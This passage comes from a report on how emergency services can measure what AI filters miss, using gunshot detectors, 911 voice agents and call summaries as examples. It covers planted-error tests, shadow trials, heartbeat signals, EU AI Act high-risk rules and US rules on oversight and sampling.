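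Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* gives an example closer to emergency work. Its author, Kevin Sofen, a technology consultant to fire departments, knows a software developer who hides errors in his product's AI output to see whether users catch them, and most don't. The article doesn't say how many users he tested or how obvious the errors were, so the evidence is anecdotal, but any department could repeat the test and record the results. Sofen suggests planting two or three obvious errors when a department introduces AI reports.

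He also describes a department where software used dispatch information to tick the boxes for breathing trouble before any medic had seen the patient. Medics began accepting the ticks to save time. Six months in, the medical director noticed that the charts looked complete but no longer matched the patients. Planting a few errors in the first week might have exposed the habit sooner.

Planting errors in reports can help estimate how many real errors they contain. If readers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and flag 30 real errors in the same reports, there were probably about 50 real errors. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, the readers will look more careful than they are.

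Planting an error in a summary tests the person reading it, so an agency that wants to test the filter has to plant something in the filter's input, such as a recording of a whispered call. Police could test gunshot sensors by firing rounds safely at known times and places. If the system detected all 20 test shots, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be about 14%. Tests on a quiet afternoon would also be a poor guide to how the system performs on a noisy night such as New Year's Eve.

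Testers can plant items only for the failures they have thought of. They also have to keep planted items from causing harm. An airport bag can wait while the software removes a fake gun from the X-ray image, but a dispatcher may send an ambulance to a fake address within seconds. Testing with recorded calls or in exercises is safer than planting items on live screens.

### Running a new filter unseen

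An agency can run a new filter on live data but hide its output from staff, who work as before. Copenhagen's software hid alerts in this way for its trial. A 911 centre could have a voice agent classify every non-emergency call while call-takers still answered them all, then count the emergencies that the agent would have kept from staff.

This method shows how the filter compares with current practice, but not how staff will behave once they can see its output. It also misses errors that the filter and the staff both make. The results can also go out of date. In Chicago, the share of shootings with an alert ranged from 86% in February 2023 to 70% in July, so a trial held only in winter would have given too favorable a result.

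Hiding gunshot sensor alerts also raises an ethical problem, because a hidden alert may be the only report of someone who has been shot. A city could ask someone outside the control room to watch the alerts and pass on any that suggest a victim, but police would then treat those shootings differently, and the researchers would have to analyse them separately.

### Heartbeat signals

A *heartbeat* is a short signal that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. When the signals stop, software can warn staff within minutes. Copenhagen's call-takers had no such warning when the servers went down.

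Outages reduce recall even if the filter is good. In Durham, the researchers traced eight of the 26 missed shootings, with 14 victims, to system failure or human error. Without those failures, 65% of shootings would have had an alert instead of 50%.

Warnings of sensor failure also have to reach the people who rely on the sensors. In December 2022, a 55-round shooting wounded two men in Chicago's Back of the Yards neighbourhood, and ShotSpotter raised no alert. South Side Weekly's *Missed Shots* reports that executives blamed sensors that were down, did not know when they could repair them, and wrote that they could not admit this to city officials. With a map of failed sensors in the control room, dispatchers would have known to depend on 911 calls there.

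A heartbeat signal shows only that a device is running. In 2026, Roanoke, Virginia, installed 41 gunshot detectors from Flock Safety, 30 of them in the wrong places. According to Tuccille, an internal review found that somebody had mistyped the addresses, including "Grange Ave." for "Orange Ave." The misplaced detectors could still have sent normal heartbeats, but a test sound played at a known address would have been more likely to expose the mistake. The city ended the programme that summer.

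### Review after an incident

When investigators learn of a missed shooting, they can trace it through the system to find the step that failed. They might find a dead sensor, a wall that blocked the sound or a reviewer who pressed the wrong button. The other methods can show how many shootings a system misses, but they don't explain why it missed them.

A review that starts from a miss somebody noticed cannot show how common such misses are. Noticed misses also tend to be dramatic. Chicago's police reported more than 40 misses in December 2022, according to South Side Weekly, but the one a city official demanded an explanation for was a shooting in which 55 rounds were fired.

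DeDore was more systematic and mapped every miss he could find. He sent the maps to the company, which came back several times to install more microphones. Still, the share of shootings with an alert stayed below half over the nine months. Fixing the causes of known misses may do little to prevent others.

The company blamed its results in Manhattan on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. The contract score rose above 90% in the first half of 2023. The sensors may well have improved, but more false alerts or fewer reports from police would also have raised the score.

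### What cities decided in 2025 and 2026

New York's Comptroller had advised the police not to renew the ShotSpotter contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed, saying there was no time for one. SoundThinking's results (2026) show that two delayed contracts went through in early 2025. Detroit's council voted five to four to renew its contract in June 2026, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). A SoundThinking news release (2026) lists other renewals that spring, including a five-year one in Albuquerque.

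Phoenix uses a rival system, FireFLY. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that the council extended the contract for five years in December. Police there say response times in the areas with sensors fell from 18 minutes to 12. A faster response would matter to a wounded person, but response times to alerts cannot include shots that triggered no alert.

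Chicago still has no replacement for ShotSpotter, which it switched off in September 2024. The mayor's office said then that it wanted technology that detects incidents with 95% accuracy, but whether a system meets that target depends on how the city counts misses. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city has since changed its plan for testing such systems.

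Denver is phasing out ShotSpotter by the end of 2026. CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026) reports that police have received 25,217 alerts since 2020 and found casings for 6,672 of them, or 26%. Some of the other alerts may have been real, because officers don't go to all of them. Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* explains that police respond only if an alert involves at least three shots, matches a 911 call or comes from a known hotspot. This second filter saves officers' time, but if somebody fires a single shot outside a hotspot and nobody calls 911, no officer goes to look, even when the sensors, software and reviewer have all correctly identified the shot.

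## Rules on human oversight of emergency systems

Denver's police decided for themselves which gunshot alerts officers could ignore. In the European Union, the AI Act classifies some of the software that makes such choices as *high-risk* and allows its use only with testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 5(d), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, decides who gets help first, or triages emergency patients.

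These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed, so it will not be postponed automatically if the standards are late again.

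An emergency service and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to bring a tool into compliance if it was intended for public authorities, was installed before December 2027, and has had no significant design changes since. A call-taker's assistant that counts as a medical device may instead fall under the Act's rules for products, which apply from August 2028.

### What providers and emergency services must do

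The Act divides duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, such as the ambulance service that uses it. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9) and build it to log events automatically (Article 12). The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions (Article 15).

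Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. That description fits a dispatcher who accepts a false alert better than one who relaxes because no alert has appeared. Awareness may not be enough in either case, since warnings had little effect at first in the experiment with cell images.

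Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let them reuse parts of their data-protection assessment for this. The amendments also make clear that the Act's general duty to help staff understand AI does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

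These duties would help with Copenhagen's cardiac arrest tool. The tool would need something like a status light, because hiding outages from call-takers is hard to reconcile with a duty to let people notice malfunctions.

A call-taker can override a wrong alert, but the duties would do less for patients whose cardiac arrests the model missed, because there would be no alert to override. The Act does not name recall or require anyone to estimate how many emergencies a system misses. A provider might declare only overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of missed emergencies when critical calls are rare. A regulator could reply that overall accuracy is not a "relevant" measure for such a system, and technical standards may eventually settle whether it is.

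The logging rules have a similar gap. Article 12 requires records that help identify risks, but it does not specify that a filter must keep the items it discarded. An auditor who has only a list of alerts cannot sample the discarded items. Providers must also report deaths linked to their systems, but a death may go unreported if nobody suspects the link.

### Whether a filter counts as high-risk

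All these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the entry on emergency services with examples, and the Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the same ones. The table simplifies six of them.

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
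| Software that identifies life-threatening calls waiting in a queue | High-risk | It evaluates calls, even though a call-taker decides what to do |
| Transcription that picks out keywords | Outside the entry | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Display that combines drone, robot and sensor data to show where casualties are | Covered but exempt | It organises facts without evaluating them |
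| Wildfire data used to plan where crews should wait | Covered but exempt | It prepares a decision that people evaluate and confirm |
| Wildfire system that recommends where to send crews | High-risk | It has a decisive role in dispatch |

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, although SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* expects regulators to follow them closely. The law firm says there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

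The exemption in the table comes from Article 6(3). A provider can use it if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their health or behaviour.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, then register the system in an EU database. They would also have had to enter a short summary of their grounds, but the European Union removed that requirement in the 2026 amendments. Anyone checking the database will therefore see which condition a provider relied on, but not the provider's explanation.

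The European Commission classifies a system by its purpose and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that classification, so adding a person to confirm the output does not make a system exempt. The Commission also says that a system does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks information, or labels it "useful" or "less useful". In an example about visa applications, software that sorts documents can be exempt only if it does not filter out or hide any.

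That example could matter a great deal for emergency filters, because many of them hide items. Suppose a decision aid like Rotterdam's AIDA showed a commander only the drone clips with people in them. It would hide a clip of a gas tank beside the fire if no people were in it, so the visa example supports treating the program as high-risk, provided it falls within point 5(d). Its provider could instead compare it to the exempt display of casualties, since every clip is real and the program gives no advice.

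The entry may not cover a video tool at all. It concerns emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage, and the Commission includes the display of casualties only because of its link to triage. A video tool with no link to any of these would be outside the entry, so its provider would not need the exemption. Software that ranks sensor readings for a crew already at a fire is probably outside it too. AUDREY could have withheld a gas warning from a paramedic, and P-Flash could miss a flashover, without either one evaluating a call or dispatching anyone. Depending on the product, such software might be high-risk under the separate product rules if it were a safety component of a firefighter's protective equipment.

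It is also unclear whether the entry covers systems that detect an emergency before anyone calls. According to the European Commission, they are covered only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch help. Police buy gunshot sensors to send officers to shootings, which is why an alert includes a location, but a company selling the sensors could argue that an alert is information and that police decide whether to respond. The argument for excluding Omnilert's cameras would be stronger, because their alerts go first to staff who decide whether to call the police.

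### Summaries, duplicate calls and voice agents

The Commission's emergency examples do not include software that summarises calls. Its examples on public benefits come closest. In those, a program that summarises a conversation with an applicant can be exempt if the official was present and can check the text. By the same reasoning, software that summarises a call for the 911 call-taker who heard it might be exempt in Europe. That reasoning does not hold when the summary goes to a patrol officer who did not hear the call. A provider could argue that the call-taker checks the summary first, but in some centres dispatchers read it while it is still being written.

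Transcription raises a different problem because the Commission puts it outside the entry. The provider would have none of the high-risk duties, even though a transcript that drops the word "not" can change how police arrive. One argument for this approach is that plain transcription helps call-takers with panicked callers, and heavy legal duties might delay useful software.

Vendors cannot always avoid the duties by dividing a product into parts that look harmless. If several components together influence a decision, the European Commission assesses them as one system. A transcript that feeds a summary, which then feeds a suggested priority, would therefore be part of a high-risk system. If a centre buys only the transcript, the high-risk entry would still not cover it.

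The Act also gives software that detects duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. A European version of New Orleans's screening system would do something similar by identifying repeat calls about a known crash, but it would also let callers hang up before a person has heard what they know. Since the Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the system influences the response and therefore doesn't qualify.

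Voice agents on non-emergency lines are even harder to classify. The Commission takes its meaning of "emergency call" from European telecoms law, which refers to people contacting an emergency centre to request and receive emergency relief. Someone who calls to complain about a neighbour's barking dog has no such aim, even if the neighbour is lying injured inside. A provider could therefore argue that its agent doesn't handle emergency calls. But the agent has to decide which callers need urgent help, much as the high-risk software for waiting calls does. The Commission could settle this by adding an example to the final guidelines.

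### American rules bind few 911 centres

The main federal rules on high-impact AI apply to federal agencies, so they do not bind a city's 911 centre. The White House budget office issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight.

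These rules require tests to reflect the results an agency expects in the real world. A federal agency could reasonably take that to include missed emergencies, but the memorandum does not require it to estimate them. An agency might also argue that a summary is not the principal basis for a dispatcher's decision because it is only one input, but that argument is weak if the dispatcher has no other account of the call.

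The clearest examples of state laws that bind local police cover written reports and records. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report. The officer must sign the report, and the department must keep the first AI draft and a record of any video or audio the AI used. Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires AI-written police records to include a disclaimer and a statement that the author has checked them for accuracy.

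California's approach could help reveal omissions, because an investigator can compare the draft with the footage, but this comparison comes too late to help an officer who received a bad summary on the way to a call. Montana's 24-hour rule for plate lists affects what officers see before a stop, but it deals with outdated entries and does not require police to count the wanted cars their plate readers miss.

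Professional bodies' standards are binding only if a state, a centre or a contract adopts them. NENA's standard is that centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, which measures delay, not whether anyone recognised the emergency. In a joint 2015 standard, APCO and NENA recommend that centres review at least 2% of their calls for service. These reviews could catch what a filter left out if the sample included calls that software had closed. But a call that a voice agent handles without opening an incident may not count as a call for service, which would exclude it from the sample.

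APCO's forthcoming AI standard could close that gap by requiring centres to sample the calls that software kept from staff. None of the American laws and standards described here requires this or limits how many emergencies a filter may miss.

### Phased adoption and the cost of oversight

Ramos, the police chief of Beaumont, California, proposes that centres adopt AI in phases, testing and refining it at each stage before expanding its role. He warns that rushing could cause delayed responses, preventable harm and lawsuits. A 911 centre might start with transcription, while call-takers still hear every caller, then add summaries for dispatchers and finally a voice agent.

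A phased rollout protects callers only if the centre decides in advance what result would stop it from moving to the next phase. If managers look only at complaints and time saved, a filter that drops emergencies without anyone noticing will pass every phase. Success in one phase is also limited evidence about the next, since dispatchers reading a summary have not heard the caller. Each phase therefore needs its own check for omissions, such as running the new tool with its output hidden from staff before they rely on it.

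The main practical objection to human oversight is that centres lack the staff. Ramos describes shortages, high turnover, rising call volumes and burnout, and gives these as reasons to adopt AI. He suggests that dispatchers could become supervisors who step in when a call is complex or risky. Listening to every call the software handles would save the centre no time, but dispatchers who wait for the software to identify the risky calls will not hear the ones it misjudges.

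Reviewing a sample takes much less time. In the earlier example based on the Salt Lake Valley's 600,000 non-emergency calls, a voice agent kept about 564,000 calls a year from staff, including 120 emergencies it missed. Staff would have needed about 28,000 hours to answer those calls at three minutes each. Listening to a random 2% would take about 560 hours, roughly a third of one full-time job. Reviewers would expect to find two or three of the missed emergencies, with about a 9% chance of finding none. They would probably discover the problem, but often weeks too late to help the caller, and some omissions would not be audible in the recording.

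A small centre would learn much less from the same effort. If software closed 3,000 calls a year, a 2% sample would contain 60. Even if none of those were emergencies, the miss rate could still be up to about 5%, or 150 calls a year. Small centres using the same product could pool their samples, which the provider is well placed to organise. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data after a system enters service. An American centre would have to write that duty into its contract, along with a definition of a missed emergency that does not depend on staff noticing one.
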